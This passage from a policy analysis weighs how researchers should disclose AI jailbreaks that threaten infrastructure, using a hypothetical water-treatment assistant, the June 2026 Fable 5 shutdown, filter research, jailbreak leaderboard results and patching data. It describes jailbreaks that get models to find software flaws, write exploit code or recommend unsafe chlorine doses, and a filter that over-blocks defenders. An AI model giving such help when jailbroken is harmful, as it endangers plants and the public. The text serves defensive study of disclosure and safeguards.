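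The design argument depends on whether the controller limits the chlorine dose regardless of what the assistant recommends. If a hard limit blocks any dangerous dose, the jailbreak can produce bad advice but not that particular harm, and an embargo protects very little. In a 2011 comment on Schneier's post, a reader who had written control software made this point, saying that engineers normally add mechanical failsafes that no hacker can bypass. If the controller has no such limit, the plant was already at risk from an accidental error by the model or a tired employee, and the utility should hear about it as soon as possible.

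This argument concerns the missing limit rather than the jailbreak, so it gives a strong reason to tell utilities at once that they shouldn't trust the assistant with safety, but hardly any reason to show the public how to fool it. Even a hard limit would miss some unsafe doses. A controller that checks only whether a dose is within the plant's normal range would accept one that is too low for that day's water if the water is heavily contaminated.

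### Operators cannot redesign overnight

Critics of the design argument usually reply that utilities can't make the changes it calls for in time. Replacing controllers takes years, and testing changes to a large and dangerous process can cost more than the equipment. CISA and its partners note that many plants rely on older equipment that is hard to combine with AI. A utility that learns its plant needs a hard limit on chlorine doses may not have one within the week, and until it does, a published jailbreak mostly helps the attacker.

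The reply is stronger for controllers than for an assistant that only gives advice. A plant can't run without its controllers, but it ran without the assistant until recently and could do so again. As a compensating control, operators can switch the assistant off in minutes. This advantage may not last. CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they would need when it fails. A utility whose assistant had begun to adjust equipment itself would also have more of the assistant's work to replace.

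Some specialists would also argue that changing the plant need not be slow. Josh Corman of U27, a project to protect essential services, said in a mock debate at the RSAC security conference that engineering systems to withstand digital failure may be the only realistic way to protect these services soon, especially for utilities with little money. The alternative is to wait for vendors to sell secure products, which Basecamp suggests could take a long time. A physical limit on a chlorine pump would also help in case (b), against an attacker with a jailbroken chatbot. But publishing immediately gives a poor utility no time to find out that it needs the limit, pay for it and install it.

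## The case for confidential reporting

Supporters of confidential reporting want researchers to tell only the developer or the government about a jailbreak, without promising to publish it. A utility that needs a year to fund a hard limit on chlorine doses would gain little from immediate publication, and perhaps not much more from a 60-day embargo.

Advocates of confidential reporting start from the fact that some jailbreaks have no complete fix. An embargo makes sense if the danger will be smaller when it ends, as when a vendor patches a controller in the meantime. But Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If a developer can block only some versions of a technique, publishing it after an embargo still gives attackers a starting point for finding others.

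Publication also can't be undone, whereas a researcher who keeps a method secret can still publish it later. The difference matters particularly for the on-site version of the water assistant, because a prompt posted today would work on a frozen copy until the utility replaced it.

Governments may also know about threats that researchers don't. An intelligence agency might have learned that a hostile group was studying water treatment, or was already using the same jailbreak, and be unable to tell anyone. A researcher who chose a publication date without consulting the government couldn't take this into account. However, outsiders can't check an agency's claim to have such intelligence, so the agency could use it to justify almost any delay.

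All these arguments support keeping the jailbreak method confidential. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a flaw exists, because a utility needs only a warning to switch its assistant off. A developer could keep the prompt secret permanently and still warn its customers the day it learns of the flaw.

At least one maker of control systems, Emerson, seems to have told its customers about vulnerabilities privately. In 2017, Chemical Facility Security News found no public ICS-CERT notices for Emerson's Ovation control system, which now has an AI advisor. A specialist who put Ovation's share of the power-generation market at about 51% said that Emerson informed users itself. The blog pointed out that private notices are enough only if the vendor can contact every owner.

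### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A recent case outside infrastructure shows how developers can announce a flaw but withhold the method. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

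Secrecy about the method suits this case well because users can respond without knowing how the attack works. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so nobody can patch them, but users can move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say these standards don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

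The announcement still caused much confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or said how badly the attacks weakened them. Without those details, people online spread rumors that common forms of encryption were broken and banks would soon be exposed. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrencies plunged. Official messages didn't help, because on December 2 the NSA both called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades and joined CISA and the White House cyber office in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

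A water utility couldn't have told from the news whether its remote-access equipment used an affected algorithm. Naming the algorithm would have helped the utility, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. A jailbreak could pose the same problem if a warning had to be specific enough to reveal part of the method.

Anthropic does publish some findings of this kind. In July it described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected any system in use at the time. The company seems to withhold methods mainly when people already depend on the system an attack would weaken.

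Secrecy also works only until someone else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research. Jailbreaks are probably easier to rediscover, since anyone with an account can experiment on a public chatbot.

### Telling defenders first

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standing system for reporting dual-use capabilities to government early and privately. It defines these as things an AI model can do that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help with defense. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

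In their plan, a "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, reports the capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. Each type of risk would have a lead agency. The plan borrows loosely from coordinated disclosure, but instead of setting a fixed number of days, it aims to give defenders "maximal time to respond" before the public finds out. In one example, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at hacking, and the government and AI companies use that ability to help defend critical infrastructure.

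The plan suits case (b), in which an attacker gets help from a general model. A jailbreak that unlocks a model's hacking skills makes a dangerous capability publicly available, and defenders can start preparing without seeing the prompt. The plan suits case (a) much less well. Almost any model can recommend too much chlorine, so doing so isn't a dangerous capability. The danger is that staff might follow the advice. A coordinator looking for dangerous capabilities might well set the water assistant report aside.

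Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of these capabilities were too vague. Companies worried about liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little if they doubted the law would protect them.

The US government has since started to build something similar. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and others, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteer, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) criticized the order for covering how to benchmark flaws found by AI but not how to report them to defenders, the part O'Brien and colleagues had worked out in most detail.

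### Protected information about the grid

A researcher who reports a flaw to an agency may fear that somebody will obtain the report through a public-records request. For electricity, US law offers some protection through a category called Critical Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). It covers information held by a federal agency about important parts of the grid, if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) or the Energy Secretary has designated that information as CEII.

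The statute, reproduced on GovInfo, forbids federal, state and local authorities to release critical electric infrastructure information (CEII) under public-records laws. It calls for sanctions on FERC and Energy Department staff who knowingly leak this information, but agencies may share it with utilities and the industry's information-sharing centers. A CEII designation lasts at most five years unless officials renew it, and courts can review designations.

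An energy bill that passed the House but stalled in the Senate in 2015 and 2016 would have had the Energy Department test grid products and treat reports of their flaws as CEII. The blog Chemical Facility Security News argued that this was bound to fail, because CEII rules stop agencies, but not independent researchers or vendors, from releasing information. The rules might also have kept ICS-CERT from warning other industries that used the same devices, such as water. The blog suggested telling registered power companies first and everyone else after a set period, perhaps two months.

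In 2021 Congress created a voluntary testing program, Energy Cyber Sense, with its own database of flaws. According to GovInfo, agencies may not release the program's information under public-records laws if the Energy Secretary reasonably foresees that disclosure could harm the security of the energy sector. This rule also binds only public authorities. Someone who jailbroke a grid assistant and reported it to the program could still post the prompt online the next day. A report about a water assistant probably wouldn't qualify for protection.

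These laws cover what officials may release but not what they should do when they receive a report, which turned out to matter more in June 2026.

### The Claude Fable 5 shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

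*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the finding reached officials. They report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to the White House during a scheduled call about something else. Officials suggested telling the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of other companies' models were also a concern.

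Other accounts differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes an urgent report from Amazon, along with calls to officials from at least five other companies. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that Amazon went to the Commerce Department before it told Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. It is therefore still unclear whether Amazon met the most basic requirement of coordinated disclosure, which is to tell the vendor first.

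An Anthropic source quoted by Axios said that at 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

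The administration and Anthropic disagreed about almost everything that led up to this. The administration's case comes largely from unnamed officials and a post by White House adviser David Sacks, covered in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic made its case in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and through sources who spoke to reporters.

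| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic have a chance to act first? | Officials spent hours asking it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused | It got a 90-minute ultimatum with no details of the threat |
| How serious was the finding? | It gave access to dangerous hacking abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block | It was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find |
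| Was a recall justified? | Yes, until Anthropic fixed the jailbreak | No; the same standard would halt new releases across the industry |
| Had a China-linked group gained access? | Officials suspected so, according to Semafor's unnamed source | The White House never raised this in its talks about the jailbreak |

A government might have reasons for the suspicion about China that it can't explain. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, notes that Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the suspicion was based on.

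Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, doubted that the Amazon report described a jailbreak. Anthropic had privately shown Moussouris the report and asked for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had made the kind of ordinary defensive requests that security teams need a model to answer. Moussouris thought the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defense.

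Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris had read the report but acknowledged that other signatories hadn't, and believed no other outside expert had. The other signatories relied on their general experience and the word of someone Anthropic had chosen. The administration's supporters couldn't check the evidence either. Confidentiality kept the method from attackers but left hardly anyone able to judge whether the government's response was proportionate.

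The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and, Anthropic says, found them extraordinarily strong.

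This outcome partly supports both sides. Anthropic blocked the technique within three weeks, which the administration had wanted and Moussouris thought could not meaningfully be done. But the block also led to refusals of defenders' requests, as Moussouris had predicted. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have acted as quickly on Amazon's private report alone. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no directive if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

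### A report without a process

A flaw in a controller would normally have gone through a coordinator such as CISA. The Fable 5 finding reached senior officials through phone calls, and they acted about a day later. The clearinghouse was still only a plan, nine days old. There was no agreed way for government and industry to judge severity (Anthropic and its partners began drafting a scale only afterwards), no timetable for a fix and no obvious way for the company to appeal. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground".

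The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues describe could have stepped in between the phone calls and the directive. It could have asked technical staff to compare Fable 5 with other models before anyone switched Fable 5 off. Anthropic says it was able to run that test. If officials did have evidence that a hostile group was using the jailbreak, they might reasonably have acted before the results came in. But a process could also have let them show that evidence to a few people at the company in confidence.

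The episode may also make people less willing to report. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. Independent researchers might hesitate too, because it isn't clear that even Jassy expected a shutdown. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to take part in the clearinghouse, so there should at least be an official channel for the next report.

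### When an operator depends on the model

The Miami Herald reported that businesses in critical infrastructure, finance and health care lost, without notice, AI systems built into their daily work. It didn't name a utility among them. If the integrator in the water-utility example had built the hosted assistant on Fable 5, the assistant would probably have stopped working on a Friday night. Staff who used it only for advice could have gone back to their usual methods, but a plant that let it adjust equipment would have had to return to manual control within hours.

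Switching to another model might not be quick. Anthropic's older models stayed online, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check before switching whether their validation procedures or sector rules required a review. The law firm also told them to look for hidden connections to the suspended models in other vendors' tools. A small utility might not know which model its assistant used until the assistant stopped working. A utility outside the United States would have been worse off, because the order targeted foreign users and could have kept the utility cut off even if Anthropic had found a way to restore service to Americans.

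The shutdown would not have affected the on-site version, whose frozen copies would have kept running and stayed vulnerable to the jailbreak. To protect those plants, somebody would have to tell their operators what was wrong, and the directive didn't explain the specific concern even to Anthropic.

An operator can prepare for this by keeping a tested fallback, as it would for a power cut. Officials could help by giving critical services advance notice or a short exemption, unless the model itself was endangering those services.

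### Secrecy and reputations

Open-ended secrecy suits a developer that wants to hide a flaw, because it removes the pressure to pay for a fix. Utilities may then keep buying the product without knowing about the flaw. Some bounty agreements already come close to open-ended secrecy, because they forbid researchers to discuss jailbreaks even after they are fixed.

Telling operators privately answers only part of this objection. Chemical Facility Security News argued in 2017 that public notices also let outsiders question a vendor's account of the risk, and let investors, company managers and regulators ask why a plant hasn't acted. None of them can do this if the only person who knows about a jailbreak is the engineer who received a private notice.

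A government recipient could press the developer for a fix, but it might also keep the matter secret for its own reasons. A partial safeguard, based on the CEII rules, would be to make secrecy lapse unless someone renews it and to let a court review the decision. The term for a jailbreak report could be much shorter than the five years in those rules. Anyone seeking to extend it would have to show that the method was still dangerous and that the affected operators had been warned.

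For the water assistant, that could mean keeping the prompt secret for as long as any utility runs a frozen copy, while the integrator immediately tells every customer that the assistant can be made to recommend unsafe doses. If the integrator refused, the researcher would need to be free to report the problem to CERT/CC or warn the utilities directly. A notice sent to hundreds of utilities would probably leak, but if it left out the prompt, the leak would hurt the integrator's sales more than it would endanger the plants.

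## Can a jailbreak be fixed during an embargo?

Supporters of an embargo assume that somebody will use the delay to make the flaw less dangerous. For a controller, this usually means that the vendor writes a patch and operators install it. For a jailbreak, "fix" can mean at least four measures, which vary in who can carry them out, how long they take and how well they last.

### Four kinds of fix

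| Fix | What it does | Who can do it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one prompt | Rejects the reported text and close copies of it | The developer, or an integrator with its own filter | Hours to days |
| Training a filter | Teaches a separate, smaller AI system to recognize a family of similar prompts or answers | The developer, or an integrator with the right staff | Days to weeks |
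| Retraining the model | Teaches the model itself to refuse | The developer, or anyone with the skills if the model is free to download | Weeks to months, often as part of a new version |
| Limiting the deployed system | Restricts what a bad answer can lead to | The integrator and the operator | Minutes to switch a feature off, months to add and test a hard limit |

The times for blocking a prompt and for retraining are rough estimates, because developers seldom publish them.

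Blocking one prompt is the quickest fix but the least useful, since an attacker can reword it. A filter covers more variations and leaves the model unchanged, though it may also block harmless questions. Retraining can affect any answer the model gives, so the developer has to retest the whole model.

Limiting the deployed system doesn't stop the jailbreak. In the water-utility example, a software check would reject any chlorine dose outside the plant's safe limits, whether the bad recommendation came from an attacker or an ordinary mistake. Limiting the system is also the only one of the four options that the integrator and the utility can always carry out without the developer.

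### How quickly developers can respond

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. It used a language model to write up to 1,000 variations on each of six known attack strategies, then trained a filter on those variations to screen users' prompts.

Given one example of each strategy, the best filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of altered versions absent from its training data by 93.6%. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the team trained the filter without variations of the examples, and 1.3% of the time with the full set. The filter only slightly increased refusals of harmless questions.

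The three models in this experiment are long out of date, and the team chose the altered attacks in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could study the finished filter and design around it. They also warn that a rapid response may not be enough where a single answer can cause serious harm. An unsafe chlorine recommendation could cause such harm if nobody at the plant questioned it.

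Developers have since made filters that need less computing power. A later system from Anthropic screens all traffic with a simple probe of the model's internal activity, and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter that checks both sides of the conversation. It adds about 1% to the computing power required.

Before Claude Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a filter in less than three weeks, well within a 45-day embargo. But Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because its newest model was offline until the government was satisfied. The filter's 99% success rate applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and other ways of getting the same behavior might still work.

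OpenAI has fixed some problems even faster. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have used them to take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. The security company Aurascape reported a different flaw in ChatGPT's agent feature in August 2025, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks. All three flaws were in the software around the model, which engineers can usually repair without retraining the model.

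OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on biological misuse is closer to the jailbreak problem. Between May and August 2025, AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded by changing its products, enforcing its rules more strictly and training its filters further. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

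Fixing some jailbreaks takes more than a new filter. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard system instead of trying to patch the vulnerability.

These cases help explain why Google and Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both have a point, since a developer with good filters can often block a reported family of prompts within weeks, but building safeguards that resist most new families takes much longer.

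### How well the fixes last

Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, measured how many universal jailbreaks remained in leading models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known ingredients. It chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The team counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

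The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. The expert's smaller set produced 385 in Grok 4.5 and 231 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither search found any in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Timm and colleagues, developers block exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying mechanism often still works in a new form. A new model version can also fix one weakness and leave others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. It isn't clear whether SpaceXAI set out to fix biology or the improvement was a side effect.

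FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is encouraging, but it left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are more expensive and can work better on strong safeguards. It also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, although the trade publication CybersecAsia reports that AISI found one within hours of testing that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

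The advantage can shift quickly between attackers and defenders. According to CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, Anthropic's defenses had withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak by January 2026. The next month, AISI developed a more powerful way to attack closed models.

None of these tests covered water treatment. Developers have put most of their effort into biological weapons and hacking, so Timm and colleagues expect that a model with weak safeguards in those areas is probably weak elsewhere too. Even a model that does well on their test may have had no training against giving unsafe advice about chlorine.

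A fix made during an embargo may block the reported prompt while the general method remains useful to attackers. After such a fix, publishing an explanation of why the prompt worked could be riskier than publishing the exact prompt, which could be fairly harmless.

### What the NIST argument proves

In its June 2026 news release on Apostol Vassilev's proof, NIST concludes that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules, which is a broader claim than the theorem itself.

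Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats guardrails as a "checker", written *C*. Given a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, the checker returns *C(T, p)* = 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof that it can verify. The main theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement *T*, concerning prompts the policy forbids, for which *C(T, p)* never equals 1, whatever the proof. The argument adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a famous result about the limits of mathematical proof:

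1. Choose a large number *n*. For a forbidden prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*".
2. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. The statement must therefore be true for some of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker verifies the statement for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to store. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n*.
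4. If the program ever produced an *x*, a program shorter than *n* would have output it, and the verified statement would be false. So the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many.

The truth that the checker misses is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the argument. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy is a further inference. The same theorem would apply to a filter that refused every question, even though nobody could jailbreak it.

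A second theorem covers real models, which limit prompt length. Its proof is less convincing because it allows the chosen statement to be false for every forbidden prompt, in which case no truth has been missed. Vassilev also makes a simpler practical argument, without Gödel, that modern models accept such long prompts that no organization could test every possible one.

The record of broken safeguards therefore supports the prediction that developers won't achieve complete robustness better than the theorem does. But an embargo doesn't require complete robustness. Control-system vendors can't promise that their products have no other flaws, but a patch for the reported flaw is still worth waiting for. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a jailbreak, and that prompts that worked against old rules may fail against new ones.

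The proof doesn't establish how long any particular fix will last. NIST advises organizations to limit the damage from successful attacks so that they can recover quickly. In a plant, this is mostly the responsibility of the integrator and the utility.

### Hosted models

A short embargo could work for the hosted version of the water assistant, mainly because customers don't have to install anything. However, a fix can still reach some customers later than others. Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own services, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms waited longer.

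The same speed can cause trouble in a plant, where engineers normally test each change before they rely on it. When the new filter for Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic routes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the water assistant ran on a service that worked similarly, some of its recommendations could suddenly come from a model nobody had tested with that plant's data. The service would send a notice of the switch to the integrator's software, but the operator might not see it.

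A filter against unsafe chlorine advice could also block a legitimate question during an emergency. An operator who has just discovered an overdose might ask the assistant how to respond, in words that closely resemble the jailbreak. CISA and its partners already list the gradual drift of AI models among the risks that operators must manage, and a sudden filter change raises a similar problem. The integrator could reduce the risk by testing the assistant on a saved set of routine and emergency questions after every change, ideally with some notice from the developer.

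### Frozen and open-weight models

A new filter in the developer's data center doesn't protect a copy of the model that runs on a plant's own server. That copy stays vulnerable until the utility installs a fix on the server. If the server has no outside connection, the developer also can't see hundreds of failed jailbreak attempts that it might notice on a hosted service.

The hardware may limit which fixes are practical. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that small language models are attractive for local use because they need less memory and computing power, but many defenses run the model several times or add a second one. They tested defenses on two small models and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the attack. Some defenses made the system noticeably slower or more likely to refuse harmless requests. A filter could also correct the final answer only after the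 system had already taken an unsafe step, which would matter a lot if the water assistant began to adjust equipment itself.

An open-weight model is a trained model that its developer publishes for anyone to download. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have.

In case (a), where someone jailbreaks the utility's own assistant, an open-weight model on a plant server is much like any other frozen copy. An ordinary user can type prompts but can't alter the model. The integrator may be better off with an open-weight model than a closed one, because it can retrain an open-weight model without waiting for the developer.

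In case (b), where an attacker uses a general model against a utility, fixing an open-weight model during an embargo helps very little, because the attacker can keep the vulnerable version indefinitely. Timm and colleagues point out that someone who runs the model can also interfere directly with how it produces answers, while the provider of a hosted model can add extra layers of defense.

### How fast plants install updates

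No one has published figures on how quickly utilities update on-site AI assistants. The closest evidence is *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017), by Brandon Wang and colleagues, which tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices through three years of internet scans. Fewer than 30% had been patched within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure.

Those 60 days began when the flaw became public, after any private embargo. If utilities patched the on-site assistant at the same rate, and the embargo ended as soon as the integrator had a fix ready, more than 70% of the copies would still be vulnerable two months later.

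The sample is unusual, though, because it includes only devices exposed to the internet, which well-run plants try not to have. Owners who leave equipment exposed may also be careless about updates, in which case isolated plants would be better at updating. But operators of isolated plants may feel safer and put updates off until the next planned outage. The scans would also miss operators who responded to a flaw by restricting access to the device instead of updating its software.

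Scan data is also noisy. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2019), in *Industrial Control Systems*, examined three weeks of scans from December 2018 covering three common industrial protocols. Removing bad data, repeat sightings and honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers) reduced about 196,000 responses to roughly 24,000 real devices. Some of those devices changed address during the scans, which makes it hard to tell an upgraded device from a different one.

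An AI assistant might get updates sooner than a controller, because a plant can keep running without the assistant's advice. But a utility that regards the assistant as optional may not give it much attention.

Plants that can't install a patch need some other protection, and vendors often don't suggest one. In *I Can’t Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) reviewed all 1,391 entries in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Only about 13% came with specific advice on what to do instead of patching. Most of the catalog concerns ordinary software, such as operating systems, but they estimated that 65% of the entries could affect industrial sites.

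Huff and colleagues then worked out 252 alternative measures for 198 of the flaws, using public descriptions of how the attacks worked. The most common was to divide the network so that an attacker in one part can't reach another. That would help less against a jailbreak by an employee authorized to use the assistant, although it could keep a manipulated assistant from reaching the pumps. The check on doses and the off switch are more useful against bad advice.

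Research on jailbreaking the water assistant would therefore be ready to publish at different times for its two versions. A researcher who waited only for the developer's filter could publish while every on-site copy was still vulnerable. The delays below are estimates, and the last column lists what would make them more reliable.

| Version | Available fix | Who applies it | Likely delay | What would settle it |
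|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Filter against the reported family of prompts | Developer | Days to about three weeks, if it accepts the report | Whether the developer treats unsafe chlorine advice as a flaw, and published figures on its repair times |
| Hosted | Software check on doses | Integrator, using limits from each utility | Unknown, perhaps weeks | A trial with one plant's limits, including unusual water conditions |
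| On-site | New filter or retrained model | Integrator prepares it, with the developer's help if the model is closed; each utility tests and installs it | Unknown, probably months | A test on the plant's own server, and the integrator's records of past updates |
| On-site | Software check on doses | Integrator prepares it; each utility tests and installs it | Unknown, weeks to months | Whether the utility can install it without stopping treatment |
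| Both | Switching the assistant off | Utility | Minutes after a warning arrives | A drill showing that staff can run the plant without it |

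## Does delay protect infrastructure?

An embargo allows time to fix a jailbreak, but it protects a utility only if attackers would have used the published jailbreak and don't find it themselves first. Most evidence on both points concerns ordinary software flaws, so it only partly applies to jailbreaks.

### What happens after publication

Dragos was tracking more than 3,000 flaws in industrial products disclosed between 2010 and early 2021. More than 400 of them had a public exploit, a ready-made attack that anyone could download. In *Examining ICS/OT Exploits*, Baines reports a median of 24 days from disclosure to the first public exploit, excluding exploits written by the people who discovered the flaw, because they often publish the two together. With those included, the median exploit appeared a day before the flaw's entry in the US government's database.

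Many plants need longer than 24 days to install a patch. But the 24-day figure describes only flaws that eventually got a public exploit, and most flaws never did. Baines suggests that a flaw with no public exploit after 120 days may never get one.

Researchers' choices strongly affect these numbers. Luigi Auriemma, who published the SCADA flaws without notice, contributed to about 90% of the industrial exploits released in 2011. The share of flaws with a public exploit fell from 38% for those disclosed that year to 8% for those disclosed in 2020. Baines thinks the 2020 drop may have happened because researchers sold more findings to the Zero Day Initiative, whose terms bar them from publishing what it buys. If so, researchers can reduce the supply of ready-made attacks by publishing less, though skilled attackers can still write their own.

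Publishing a jailbreak in full usually gives defenders no such interval, because the prompt is itself the exploit and any reader can paste it in. Readers of a software advisory still have to work out an attack. A warning that omits the prompt would also leave attackers some work, though it might take them less than 24 days.

Attackers are known to use only a minority of the flaws that researchers publish. In 2021, Dragos reported a share of roughly 10%, which comes to 54 flaws. EmberOT, which sells industrial security monitoring, found that only 29 of 2,203 flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, or 1.3%, appear in CISA's catalog of known exploited flaws, according to Weekly Voice's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026).

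The two percentages differ partly because Dragos started with flaws that had a public exploit, while EmberOT started with flaws rated as highly severe. The gap is what one would expect if public exploits encourage attacks, but it doesn't prove that they do, because exploit writers and attackers may prefer the same flaws.

### Why known attacks are an undercount

Baines calls the 10% figure a minimum, because few plants can see what happens on their controllers and supervisory systems. A flaw enters CISA's catalog only after somebody notices an attack and traces it to that flaw. If a pump trips, the staff may restart it and never look for an intruder. The figure could also rise with time, since flaws disclosed in late 2025 had been public for only a few months when EmberOT released its count in March 2026.

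Some attacks, such as logging in with a default password, don't involve a cataloged flaw. Jailbreaks don't usually get CVE identifiers either, so neither count would include an attack that relied on a jailbreak.

Attackers also sometimes start before disclosure. Illumio, a security company, cites a finding by its competitor CrowdStrike that 42% of exploited flaws came under attack before they were public. An embargo did not stop the attackers who already knew about those flaws, but it may have helped with the other 58%. The finding covers software in general, and control systems may differ. Danen of Red Hat, an open-source software company, argues in CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits “Minus Seven Days”* that when attacks begin a week before disclosure, the patch "almost doesn't matter". Until the patch arrives, a utility has to rely on its other defenses,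 known as compensating controls.

### AI-assisted attacks on utilities

In January 2026, an unknown attacker used general AI models against the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help analyze them.

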